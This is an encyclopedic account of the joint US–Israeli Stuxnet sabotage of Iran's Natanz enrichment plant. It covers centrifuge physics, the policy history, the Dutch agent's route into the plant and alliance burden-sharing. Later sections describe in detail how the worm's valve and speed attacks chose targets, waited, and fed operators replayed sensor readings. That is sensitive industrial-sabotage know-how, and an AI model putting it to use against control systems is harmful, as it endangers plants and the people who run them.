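# Joint US–Israeli covert sabotage of Iran's enrichment program

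## Uranium enrichment at Natanz and the states that opposed it

From the mid-2000s, the United States and Israel secretly sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. Their main target was the plant near Natanz, in central Iran, where thousands of centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes in gas form) enriched uranium. Their best-known weapon was Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke some of those centrifuges while feeding the plant's operators false readings. Neither government has formally acknowledged the worm. Public knowledge rests on evidence of varying reliability: analysis of the worm's code, United Nations inspectors' counts of centrifuges at Natanz, anonymous officials' statements to reporters, and inference.

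### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.72 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Power reactors use uranium enriched to up to 5 percent, and weapons-grade usually means 90 percent, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*.

A centrifuge works on uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas at low pressure. The spinning rotor presses the heavier molecules against the wall slightly harder than the lighter ones. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) gives the resulting separation factor as exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molecular weight, v the speed of the rotor wall, R the gas constant and T the temperature. For Iran's first machine, with a wall speed of about 334 meters per second, this is only about 1.07 at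 room temperature. A current circulating inside the rotor multiplies the effect by carrying the lighter gas to the top and the heavier gas to the bottom, and centrifuges typically reach factors of 1.2 to 1.5. Because separation depends strongly on speed, designers run rotors close to the limit of what the material can withstand.

One centrifuge produces too little gas, at too low an enrichment level, to be useful. Engineers therefore pipe many together into a cascade, in which machines in series raise the enrichment level and machines in parallel raise the amount of gas produced. The early cascades at Natanz had 164 machines each.

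The separative work unit, or SWU, measures how much enrichment a machine or plant performs. The number of SWU equals the total value of the product and waste minus the value of the feed, where each stream's value is its mass in kilograms times V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)], and x is its share of uranium-235. Producing a kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 SWU if the waste holds 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting from 3.5 percent reactor fuel takes about 54 SWU if the waste is left at the natural level. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore done nearly three quarters of the work of making bomb material, and a country with a stock at 60 percent, the level Iran later reached, has done nearly all of it.

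A state's breakout time, the time it needs to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, is roughly the separative work units (SWU) still required divided by the SWU its plant can perform in a year. Switching from fuel to bomb material can also be quick, because each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, which operators can flush in under an hour. Wood and colleagues explain that operators can feed a cascade's own low-enriched product back into it and start converting that product to weapons-usable uranium within days.

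Wood and colleagues estimated that 12 cascades (1,968 machines) working on 3.5 percent uranium could produce 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, and that 36 cascades could produce three times as much. These figures imply around two SWU per centrifuge per year or more, which overstated the Iranian machines' output. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) used inspectors' data to calculate the actual output and found that the average never quite reached one SWU per centrifuge per year.

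*Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* (Albright and Stricker, 2011) reported that in January 2011 the United States estimated Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at Natanz. Albright and Stricker's own Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, thought preparation and better-running centrifuges could cut that to six months. They also expected inspectors to notice the diversion of fuel within two months, long before Iran had finished, which made openly using Natanz to produce bomb material unattractive. A secret second plant worried them more, since 1,000 of the advanced centrifuges Iran was developing could match 5,000 of its old ones and would be far easier to hide.

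### The IR-1 and the plant

The older centrifuges were IR-1s, which broke often even without sabotage. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had copied blueprints of the Dutch design while working for the European enrichment company Urenco, and his network later sold parts and drawings to Iran. The Dutch original also broke too often, and Albright and Walrond concluded that Iran had not fixed the problem.

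An IR-1 centrifuge can be wrecked in several ways. Its rotor consists of four thin aluminum tubes joined by three flexible steel bellows. A rotor this long has natural bending frequencies that it must pass through as it accelerates to working speed, and the bellows damp the vibration so that it doesn't shake itself apart. If the gas pressure rises too far, uranium hexafluoride condenses on the wall, throws the rotor off balance and makes it crash. The shock can destroy other centrifuges in the cascade. All the parts need very exact machining, which Iran may never have mastered.

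Iran's engineers adapted to breakages in the IR-1 centrifuge. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite unnamed officials who said the IR-1 was meant to spin 1,064 times a second, but that Iran often ran it at 1,007 to reduce breakage. Van Dine (2017), in *After Stuxnet*, adds that Iran lowered the gas pressure, giving up some output, and fitted valves that could isolate a failing centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running. Iran could make IR-1s in large numbers, so it could tolerate losing some.

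It is uncertain how many centrifuges Natanz lost in an ordinary year. Officials close to the inspectors told Albright and colleagues that failures could amount to ten percent a year. At the peak of 8,692 installed machines, in November 2009, that would mean some 870 a year, or more than two a day. Iran Times (2019) reported that 20 to 30 percent regularly failed, though this may not be an annual rate. The ten percent figure is the better baseline for the Stuxnet years because it dates from them and is explicitly annual. Either way, the frequent failures helped conceal sabotage, and they make it hard to tell how many centrifuges the sabotage broke.

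At Natanz, Iran built a small pilot plant above ground and two large underground halls with room for 50,000 centrifuges. Iran is usually thought to have put the halls underground to protect them from air attack. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a surface building full of delicate rotors would have been an easy target. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, an arrangement known as an air gap, presumably to keep outsiders from reaching them over a network. To infect them, someone had to carry malicious code inside, knowingly or not, on a removable drive or a piece of equipment.

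### The dispute over Iran's aims

Iran has always said its program is peaceful. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iran has signed, does not forbid enrichment, but it requires members without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Iran did not meet these obligations. It had worked on centrifuges in secret for more than 15 years before an opposition group exposed the program in 2002, and it had not declared its enrichment experiments.

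Inspectors later found evidence that is hard to reconcile with a program for generating electricity. One item was a 15-page document on casting uranium metal and machining it into hemispheres, a shape used in bombs. Iran said the Khan network had supplied the document without being asked. Other governments gave the IAEA papers that appeared to describe work on detonators and on a missile nose cone for a nuclear warhead, but Iran said these papers were forged.

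The size of the plant does not settle whether Iran wanted fuel or weapons. Iran could argue that it needed its own fuel because foreign suppliers might cut it off. Wood and colleagues give that argument some support, calculating that even if domestic enrichment costs three times the market price, it adds less than a tenth to the cost of nuclear power. But they also calculate that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Natanz never came close to the capacity needed to fuel such a reactor. By 2011 Albright and Walrond thought it unlikely ever to fuel a reactor the size of the one at Iran's Bushehr power station, but still judged it able to produce material for bombs.

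In November 2007 the American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, mainly because of international pressure. The finding covered organized work on the weapon itself, not enrichment. Iran rejected it, saying it had never had a weapons program to halt. Israeli and German intelligence accepted that the work had stopped but held that Iran revived it in 2005, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, an article in Zero Day, the newsletter of Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet. David Albright, the physicist and former inspector who heads the Washington institute, says the work resumed, but on a much smaller scale and largely as computer simulation.

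Producing fissile material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and Iran kept enriching uranium whether or not anyone was designing a warhead. The dispute over warhead work therefore matters less for Natanz. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* describes Iran's policy after 2003 as hedging, or building up the ability to make a weapon without making one. On that reading, Iran could truthfully say that it had not decided to build a bomb, and could cite a religious ruling against nuclear weapons by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Its opponents could see that the time it would need to build one was shrinking. That time was down to weeks by October 2023, though until mid-2024 American intelligence judged that Iran was not doing the key work on a device.

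### Israel, the United States and secret action

Israel had the most to lose if the program succeeded. It is small, and most of its people live in a few cities, so even a handful of bombs could destroy it. Iran's leaders had long called for Israel's disappearance, and Iran supported armed groups on Israel's borders, including Hezbollah in Lebanon. A nuclear-armed Iran could have backed such groups with less fear of retaliation. Iran itself faced two nuclear-armed adversaries with stronger conventional forces, Israel and the United States, which partly explains why it wanted the option of a bomb.

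The United States was safer than Israel and, as the strongest state in the world, could do things that Israel could not: cut foreign banks off from the dollar, veto or push through resolutions in the UN Security Council, and drop bombs heavy enough to threaten deeply buried halls. It also held most of the centrifuge equipment that Libya had bought from Khan's network and then given up. Its worries were more diffuse, chiefly about its allies in the Gulf, the spread of nuclear weapons to other states in the region, and the risk that Israel would start a war and draw it in.

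Both governments chose to act in secret. In a covert action, the sponsor means to stay hidden or at least unacknowledged, though the target may know it has been attacked, as with an unexplained explosion at a factory. In a clandestine operation, such as a wiretap, the sponsor wants the target to notice nothing. Stuxnet was meant to be both, so that Iranian engineers who found broken centrifuges would blame faults in the machines. Deniability, a sponsor's ability to escape open responsibility, can outlast the secret itself. Journalists have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel for years, but neither government has had to answer for it formally.

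### Timeline, 2002–2026

- August 2002: The National Council of Resistance, an Iranian dissident group, reveals secret nuclear sites, including Natanz. Western intelligence services probably supplied the information.
- November 2003: Iran suspends enrichment while it negotiates with European governments. American intelligence later dates the halt in weapons work to the same fall.
- 2006: Iran resumes enrichment work in January and starts testing its first full cascade in April. In July the UN Security Council demands that it stop.
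- Fall 2007: A Dutch agent secretly installs Stuxnet on machines in Iran, by Zero Day's account.
- Late 2009 to 2010: Iran removes about 1,000 IR-1s at Natanz, an unusually large number. Security researchers discover Stuxnet in 2010.
- 2015 and 2018: Iran accepts limits on enrichment in a deal with the United States and five other powers. Washington withdraws from it three years later.
- July 2020 and April 2021: Explosions hit Natanz twice. The first destroys about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*.
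- June 2025: Israel and the United States bomb Iran's nuclear sites. The attack begins on the day inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts.
- February to June 2026: The two countries go to war with Iran on February 28. A ceasefire follows on April 8, and on June 18 Washington and Tehran sign a memorandum on ending the war.
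- December 2026: There is still no final agreement, although Iran's foreign minister says talks remain possible, as Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports. The three enrichment plants known to have been operating in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

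## What the United States and Israel each put in and got out

When Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, President George W. Bush had few ways to stop it. The main account of his choice is *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on 18 months of interviews with unnamed American, European and Israeli officials. European governments disagreed about how much sanctions would hurt their own economies. Bush had little credibility in accusing Iran because he had wrongly accused Iraq of rebuilding its nuclear program. Vice President Dick Cheney and other hawks urged him to consider bombing. His administration reviewed the military options several times and concluded that a strike would inflame a region already at war and might not work.

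Kamiński (2020), in *Operation “Olympic Games”*, adds details from memoirs. Michael Hayden, who headed the National Security Agency (NSA) and then the CIA, recalled plans for a long series of raids on Iran's air defenses before any aircraft could attack the nuclear sites. Bush wrote that he always kept force available as a last resort. He also thought that the November 2007 intelligence estimate, which found that Iran had halted its weapons work, constrained him on military action.

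General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit inside the US Strategic Command, joined intelligence officials in offering Bush another option. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years with little effect. Cartwright's group proposed attacking the computers that controlled the centrifuges, an operation that American officials reportedly code-named Olympic Games. They would first plant a small program called a beacon to map how the plant's controllers connected to its machines. Programmers would then write a worm to fit the map. One participant told Sanger that the goal was only to "throw a little sand in the gears." Bush was skeptical but approved the plan. Hayden later wrote that everyone involved knew Iran's program could be slowed but not stopped, so the partners hoped to gain time.

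### Israel's request and Obama's decision

In early 2008, according to press reports that Kamiński cites, Israel asked Washington for bombs that could reach the underground halls at Natanz, for refueling equipment, and for permission to fly over Iraq. Bush refused, which is among the better-supported facts in the story. *U.S. thwarted Israeli plan to bomb Iranian nuclear facility* (Physics Today, 2009) notes that Pentagon officials confirmed to the Washington Post that the US had rejected the request for bombs. In September 2008, an American official told Reuters that the Pentagon had turned down an Israeli request for "offensive" items.

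In January 2009 the New York Times reported, in a story Reuters relayed, that instead of providing the bombs, Bush had told the Israelis he had authorized covert action against Iran's program. The White House could not tell whether Israel had decided to attack or whether its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, was trying to push Bush to do more before leaving office.

Kamiński places the invitation to join the sabotage at about the time of this refusal, which is probably too late. According to Dutch reporting, American and Israeli services were working together on access to Natanz from 2004, and the worm was inside the plant by the fall of 2007. If those dates are right, Israel was already a partner when it asked for the bombs, and Bush was pointing to an operation that at least some Israelis knew well.

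Olympic Games had not yet done much damage when Barack Obama inherited it. Days before the inauguration, Bush urged him to preserve both it and the secret drone campaign in Pakistan, and Obama did. The operation's planners then met him regularly in the White House Situation Room with a giant foldout diagram of Iran's nuclear facilities. They told him what the latest version of the worm had done, and he authorized the next step. Part of his reason for continuing was concern about what Israel would do. He told aides that if the operation failed, Israel might attack and start a regional war, leaving no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work.

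### Who supplied what

Accounts of how the two countries divided the work rely almost entirely on anonymous officials. Security researchers who analyzed the worm's code reached no conclusion about who wrote it. The code shows that whoever wrote it knew a great deal about the plant. Kamiński quotes a 2012 study by Albright and colleagues, which found that the attackers had far more inside information than inspectors' reports could have given them. The code doesn't show which country's spies collected that information.

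According to Sanger, the United States contributed the NSA's programmers, extensive laboratory space, and the centrifuges that Libya had given up. These were P-1s, the Pakistani design on which Iran based its IR-1. Officials borrowed some from storage at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee, built replicas, and ran "destructive testing" at several Energy Department laboratories. They divided the work so that even trusted staff could not guess its purpose. After some false starts, the worm wrecked a centrifuge by abruptly changing its speed. Toward the end of Bush's term, someone spread the rubble on the Situation Room table.

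Israel contributed intelligence on how Natanz operated, as well as programmers from Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, whose skills Sanger describes as rivaling the NSA's. It also seems to have run its own tests. A January 2011 New York Times report, quoted in Schneier's *More Stuxnet News*, said there were centrifuges "virtually identical to Iran's" at Dimona, the site of Israel's nuclear weapons work. Drawing on the same report, RANE's *The U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Alliance* (2011) says American and British scientists failed to get the P-1 centrifuge running properly, while the Israelis managed it with great difficulty.

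That is hard to reconcile with Sanger's later account of successful American tests. Both may be true, since a laboratory that could not keep a P-1 enriching uranium for months might still manage to spin one up and wreck it. But Iran Times noticed that the 2011 article gave Israel no role except as a test site, whereas in 2012 Sanger's sources said Israel was involved in every aspect of the program.

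Israeli officials gave a third version, in which Israeli intelligence had begun a cyber campaign against Iran's program a few years earlier and only later persuaded the Americans to join, according to the journalist Yossi Melman, whose account appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet was our idea, says Israel*. CircleID's *Israeli Officials Dispute Claims of Stuxnet's US-Israel Effort* (2012) adds the accusation that Obama was taking credit to help his re-election. The Israelis had an obvious interest in taking credit too. The joint approach to the Dutch in 2004 gives their version a little support because it came two years before Bush's decision, but looking for a way into a plant doesn't show that anyone was already building a weapon to use there.

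The dates of the technical work are also hard to reconcile. According to Iran Times's summary, the 2011 report said the project started in 2008, when Siemens, the German maker of the plant's control system, let the Idaho National Laboratory study its software for weaknesses. Sanger also writes that officials declared the worm ready near the end of Bush's term. If an agent carried a version into Natanz in 2007, either these accounts describe later versions or some of the dates are wrong.

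### The Dutch route into the plant

Sanger's sources said that engineers and maintenance workers carried the code across the air gap, some of them as spies and others unknowingly. In 2019 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the AIVD, the Dutch general intelligence service, ran the most important of these routes. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) summarizes the findings, which four intelligence sources from the Netherlands and abroad confirmed to de Volkskrant.

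The AIVD had watched Khan's network for years, and in 2000 it had broken into the email of Iran's defense establishment. After the Americans and Israelis approached it in 2004, it set up two companies with Iranian employees, references and a plausible business history. The Iranians grew suspicious of one company and it never got into Natanz, but the other, an installation firm, did. Its engineer visited the plant several times and gathered information about the control computers. The Americans and Israelis used this information to adapt the worm. Around September 2007 the engineer returned with it on a USB stick. His visits may also explain how data could leave a plant with no outside connection, which Sanger's description of beacons "phoning home" leaves unclear.

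The Volkskrant revised part of this in 2024, after two more years of work and interviews with dozens of people, 19 of them from the two Dutch intelligence services. It identified the engineer as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman, not an Iranian, whom the AIVD had recruited in 2005. He did business in Iran and had an Iranian wife with family there, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). One source said the worm had arrived on a water pump that he installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* quotes Ralph Langner, who analyzed the worm in depth, objecting that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. The pump story may be a garbled account of other equipment, and delivery by USB stick remains at least as plausible.

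In 2008, before the Stuxnet worm was publicly known, the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had been running a top-secret operation to infiltrate and sabotage Iran's weapons industry, and had recently recalled an agent for fear of an American attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Sabotage! Dutch-style* (2008) discussed the report that September. De Telegraaf's sources could not have invented the story to fit Stuxnet. The report supports the existence of a Dutch sabotage operation, but not the details of who carried what into Natanz.

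How much the Dutch knew is unclear. Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024) reports the Volkskrant's finding that neither van Sabben nor his service knew the specifics of the operation. Wouter Scherpenisse, a legal researcher, points out in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* that a service that was not informed could hardly have briefed its ministers, but one that knew would almost certainly have done so. When two members of parliament asked whether foreign partners had not told the Dutch services crucial details, the responsible minister declined to discuss any operation or to say whether the reports were right. His reply, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Six Dijkstra en Palmen* (2024), did defend the legal power to carry out "disruption," the term Dutch officials prefer to sabotage.

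The mission could have brought the Netherlands into direct conflict with Iran, the constitutional lawyer Wim Voermans told Leiden University (2024). The parliamentary committee that oversees secret operations had not heard of the mission. Other countries reportedly gave help that exposed them less. Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens system, and Britain and France made unspecified contributions.

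### Sabotage as a way to restrain an ally

Several American officials told Sanger they had a second reason for involving Israel so closely, which was to dissuade it from bombing Iran's nuclear sites. They thought Israel would hold off only if it believed the sabotage was working, and that it would believe this only if it took part in every aspect of the operation.

Hayden described the fear behind this on the record in a documentary film, saying American officials worried that the real goal of an Israeli attack "would be to drag us into war," according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Part Of Widespread Cyber-Intrusion Of Iranian Infrastructure, New Film Claims*. The worry was reasonable, since the Congressional Research Service's *Israel* warned Congress that an Israeli strike could have considerable security, political and economic repercussions, not least for the United States. There is also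 decent evidence that Bush offered sabotage as a substitute for a strike, because the New York Times reported his answer to Israel in January 2009, well before the worm became public and anyone had a reason to explain it.

The evidence that Washington gave Israel a deep role to restrain it is weaker. It comes from Sanger's unnamed officials, who spoke when it suited the administration to be seen as managing its ally. Kamiński agrees that this was the motive and adds that the operation did restrain Israel, but he relies heavily on Sanger for the operation's history and offers no separate testimony on the motive. Israel's skills and intelligence would have been reason enough to include it.

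Whether the restraint worked is even harder to establish. Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, but in 2008 it had asked the United States for bombs, tankers and a flight route, which suggests it doubted it could attack the sites effectively without them. Refusing those requests may have held Israel back as effectively as sharing the worm did, and it required much less of the United States.

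The partnership did not get Washington a promise of Israeli restraint. In Longreads' *Inside Israel’s attempts to slow Iran’s nuclear capabilities*, Matthew Kroenig, who advised the Pentagon on Iran from July 2010 to July 2011, said that Washington had asked Israel not to attack, and to give notice if it meant to, and that Israel refused both requests. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) argues that in 2011 and 2012 Israel led Washington to infer that an attack might be imminent, partly to gain leverage over American policy. By then the worm was public and Iran was still enriching. In explaining why the threat receded in the fall of 2012, *Why Netanyahu Backed Down* (Allison and Feldman, 2012) stressed a clear statement of American interests, a demonstrable commitment to Israel's security and close contact between the two countries' security officials. Joint sabotage may have contributed to that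 contact. At most, it seems to have given Israeli leaders a reason to wait while they thought it was working.

The close partnership also had a price for Washington, since American officials came to suspect that Israel had altered the code without telling them.

### Who should be expected to pay

The standard economic approach to alliances, set out in Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), treats defense as a collective good, meaning that no ally who shares the goal can easily be excluded from the benefit, or that extending it to one more ally costs little or nothing. A delay to Iran's program fits this description well, because any delay benefited both the United States and Israel.

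In their model, the "larger" ally, meaning the one that places the higher absolute value on the good, pays more than its share. For example, two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, would buy 100 and 40 units of defense if each were alone. Once they are allies and Big Atlantis has bought its 100, another unit is worth less to Little Atlantis than it costs, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The outcome is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of the money it saves on defense, as it may, but the burden usually stays lopsided. In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7 percent, though Portugal, which was small and poor, spent 7.7 percent.

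A sabotage campaign is harder to divide than an army, because an unfinished computer worm breaks no centrifuges. Suppose a hypothetical campaign requires 12 units of resources, and the delay it brings is worth 10 units to the United States and 6 to Israel. Neither will contribute 12 alone, but their combined benefit is 16, so a deal is possible. Israel will contribute at most 6 and the United States at most 10, so the American share must fall between 6 and 10. If they divide the burden in proportion to their benefits, the United States contributes 7.5 and Israel 4.5.

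Now suppose that without the campaign the exposed state will launch its own strike, which would leave the hegemon 5 worse off even after counting any delay the strike brought. The campaign is now worth 15 to the hegemon: 10 for the delay and 5 for avoiding the war. The hegemon would bear the whole burden of 12 and still be 3 better off. The exposed state gets its 6 without contributing, provided that it prefers this arrangement to launching its own strike.

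The hegemon need not be certain that the campaign will prevent a strike. If the campaign lowers the chance of one by a fraction *p*, it is worth 10 + 5*p* to the hegemon, which exceeds 12 whenever *p* is above 0.4. The exposed state therefore benefits from looking ready to attack. In the example, a believable threat saves it the 4.5 it would have paid under a proportional split. The White House faced this uncertainty in 2008, when it could not tell whether Olmert was planning a strike or applying pressure. The hegemon can also lower *p* by other means, such as withholding bombs and tankers. If that already makes a strike unlikely, sabotage can reduce the chance of one by less, and the hegemon has less reason to pay for the whole campaign.

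The real partnership partly matches this picture. The United States seems to have supplied most of the heavy equipment and laboratory work, and fear of an Israeli strike gave it a reason to keep going. But Israel did much more than Little Atlantis would. *A simple and untraditional analysis of western alliance burden‐sharing* (Boyer, 1990) lists four assumptions behind the original model: that defense is a pure public good, that allies decide without consulting each other, that they produce only one such good, and that all of them produce it equally efficiently. At least three of these did not hold for Olympic Games. The partners planned together, and they wanted restraint and influence over each other as well as delay. Each could also do some things much better than the other, so it made sense for Israel to contribute what it was good at, even if the Americans would have paid for everything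 else.

Olson and Zeckhauser also made an exception for countries in all-out war or exceptional insecurity, which might not cut their own defense effort at all when an ally does more. Britain, for example, did not cut its effort when the United States mobilized in the Second World War. Israeli leaders who saw an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence might also have kept up their own effort.

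The Netherlands' role is harder to explain because it had far less at stake than either main partner, yet it provided what one of the Volkskrant's sources called the most important way into Natanz. If the Dutch intelligence service did not know what the operation was for, it may have thought it was helping with something much smaller, such as placing a source inside the plant.

The example also assumes that the United States values the delay more than Israel does, which could be wrong. Israel had more to fear from an Iranian bomb, but the United States had far more money to spend on delaying one. Nobody has measured how much either would have paid for the delay.

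Neither government has published what it paid. Hayden reportedly told a source of the Volkskrant that developing Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion, but two security researchers doubt that figure, and it isn't broken down by country. Even full accounts might not show how much each country contributed, because the Libyan centrifuges came free and Israel had presumably built much of its intelligence network in Iran for other purposes. It is reasonable to guess from the list of what the United States supplied that it paid most of the cost, but this remains unconfirmed.

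## How Stuxnet broke centrifuges and hid the cause

Anyone can now examine Stuxnet's code, so there is much firmer evidence of how the worm worked than of who paid for it. The code shows what the attackers intended, but not how often an attack ran at Natanz or how many centrifuges broke as a result.

Analysts have recovered two main versions of Stuxnet. The valve version, from 2007 or earlier, closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the cascades. The speed version, from 2009 and 2010, changed the rotors' speed. Both attacked Siemens industrial controllers, small computers without a screen or keyboard that open valves and set motor speeds. Engineers program these controllers with Siemens's Step 7 software on a Windows computer, usually a laptop. They plug the laptop into the controller, so an infected laptop could carry Stuxnet across the plant's air gap.

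### Preparation and entry

Preparations go back to at least November 2005, when someone registered internet addresses for the worm's command servers, the outside computers from which it could fetch updates. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the sites all displayed the front page of a supposed advertising agency. Iran had not yet resumed enrichment, and by Sanger's account Bush had not yet chosen sabotage. Although registering an address is a small step, work on the worm had probably begun by then. In November 2007 someone uploaded a copy of the valve version to a public site that scans files for malware, so accounts that date the project's start to 2008 cannot be describing this version. Antivirus companies took about six years to recognize what the file was.

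The programmers first had to learn how Natanz had wired and labeled its equipment. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis by the American security company Symantec, suggests that an insider or an earlier piece of malware stole the design documents, though it presents this as speculation. The insider may have been the Dutch-run engineer who reportedly gathered information inside the plant.

The valve version did not exploit any flaw in Windows. It hid in Step 7 project files, which hold the programs that engineers load onto controllers. When someone opened an infected project, the worm installed itself and then infected other project files on the computer and on any removable drive. It could reach the controllers only if someone who worked with such files brought in an infected one. Langner inferred in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the attackers had at first been able to infect the computers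 of authorized staff directly. He wrote this six years before de Volkskrant reported the Dutch operation, so the two accounts support each other.

### The valve attack

The valve version attacked the equipment that kept Natanz running despite its unreliable centrifuges. When a sensor on an IR-1 detects dangerous vibration, fast-acting valves on its three pipes (for incoming gas, enriched gas and waste) cut it off from the cascade. But if several centrifuges in one stage are cut off, pressure builds up in the others, so Iran gave each of a cascade's 15 stages an exhaust valve to release excess gas into a dump tank. According to Langner, one Siemens S7-417 controller managed this protection system for up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

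The worm identified its target by reading the labels engineers had given devices in the controller's program. For example, it would accept "PV-A21-8-160" as a valve on centrifuge 160, in cascade 8 of module A21. It scored up to 18 cascades, the number in a module, on how well their equipment matched the expected layout. It then selected the six with the highest scores. Analysts at Albright's institute could not explain why it attacked only a third of a module, but the controller's limit of six cascades is a likely reason.

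Stuxnet then waited, typically for about a month. At least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them for a combined total of more than 297 days. Each cascade had to be either shut down or at least three days into its current run. Pressures had to be normal and the valves no longer moving. These conditions presumably ensured that the cascades were full of gas and running steadily.

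Once the conditions held, the attack followed a fixed sequence:

1. The worm recorded the plant's sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds.
2. It replayed the recording in a loop to the plant's own control program, which kept running but could no longer move the valves. The operators' screens showed the same normal readings.
3. It isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade. It left all 24 in the feed stage open, so gas kept entering, and closed off both ends, where gas normally leaves.
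4. It let pressure build until a sensor near the feed stage showed more than five times the expected level, or until a time limit of at most about two hours ran out.
5. It opened most of the remaining valves for about three minutes, blocked all changes for another seven, and went back to waiting.

The code fixed how many centrifuges to isolate in each stage but picked the starting point at random, so different machines could suffer each time. McDonald and colleagues published the numbers:

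| Stage | Centrifuges | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 (feed) | 24 | 0 |
| 11 | 20 | 14 |
| 12 | 16 | 13 |
| 13 | 12 | 10 |
| 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |

Separate pressure controllers operated the exhaust valves, which should have opened to release the extra gas. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the worm changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the controllers read any pressure as normal and kept the valves shut.

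The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) explains why a fivefold rise in pressure mattered. Gas at the rotor wall of an IR-1 is normally at about 20 to 30 torr, and uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature. Five times the normal pressure would bring the gas near or past that point, enough to unbalance a rotor. The 30 open centrifuges outside the feed stage, about 18 percent of the cascade, were the most exposed. The isolated centrifuges could also be damaged, because gas trapped inside them would heat up and might clog the small scoops that draw it out.

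Analysts disagree about the purpose of the valves that Stuxnet opened at the end of each attack. McDonald and colleagues thought the valves controlled the flow between stages. The Langner Group, Langner's consulting firm, concluded from footage of a control-room screen that the first fifteen were relief valves, because the arrows beside them pointed out of the cascade. Albright's institute also placed most of them on the line to the dump tank. If that is right, the worm ended each attack by releasing the pressure it had built up, which would make little sense if the aim was to destroy as many centrifuges as possible.

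Nobody has shown that the valve attack worked. Up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed when Natanz first started up, close to the 18 percent that the institute calculated, but inexperienced operators could also have caused the crashes.

### The speed attack

The version that changed the centrifuges' speed appeared in June 2009 and could spread by itself. By 2010 it exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and it carried stolen digital certificates that made its files look like legitimate drivers. A magazine had described one of the flaws in April 2009, and other malware had used another in November 2008.

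Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten original ones, which occurred at five organizations with a presence in Iran between June 2009 and May 2010. The first came 12 hours after the programmers compiled the variant used in it. One target was Behpajooh, an industrial automation company in Isfahan. Threatpost's *Stuxnet’s First Five Victims Provided Path to Natanz* reports that the attackers infected it with all three known variants. Another target was probably Kalaye Electric, a developer of the IR-1. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the worm infected three computers there on a single day. Companies like these had weaker security than Natanz, and the attackers could expect the companies' engineers to eventually take an infected laptop or USB stick into the plant.

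This version looked for a smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, connected to at least 33 frequency converters of two makes, one Finnish and one Iranian. A frequency converter is a power supply that sets the speed of a motor. The worm did not try to sabotage any other equipment.

Before attacking, Stuxnet checked that the motors were turning between 807 and 1,210 times a second. Each reading in that range added one to a counter, up to 60 a minute. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, which took about 13 days at the maximum rate. After each attack the counter restarted from zero, so the next wait lasted about 27 days.

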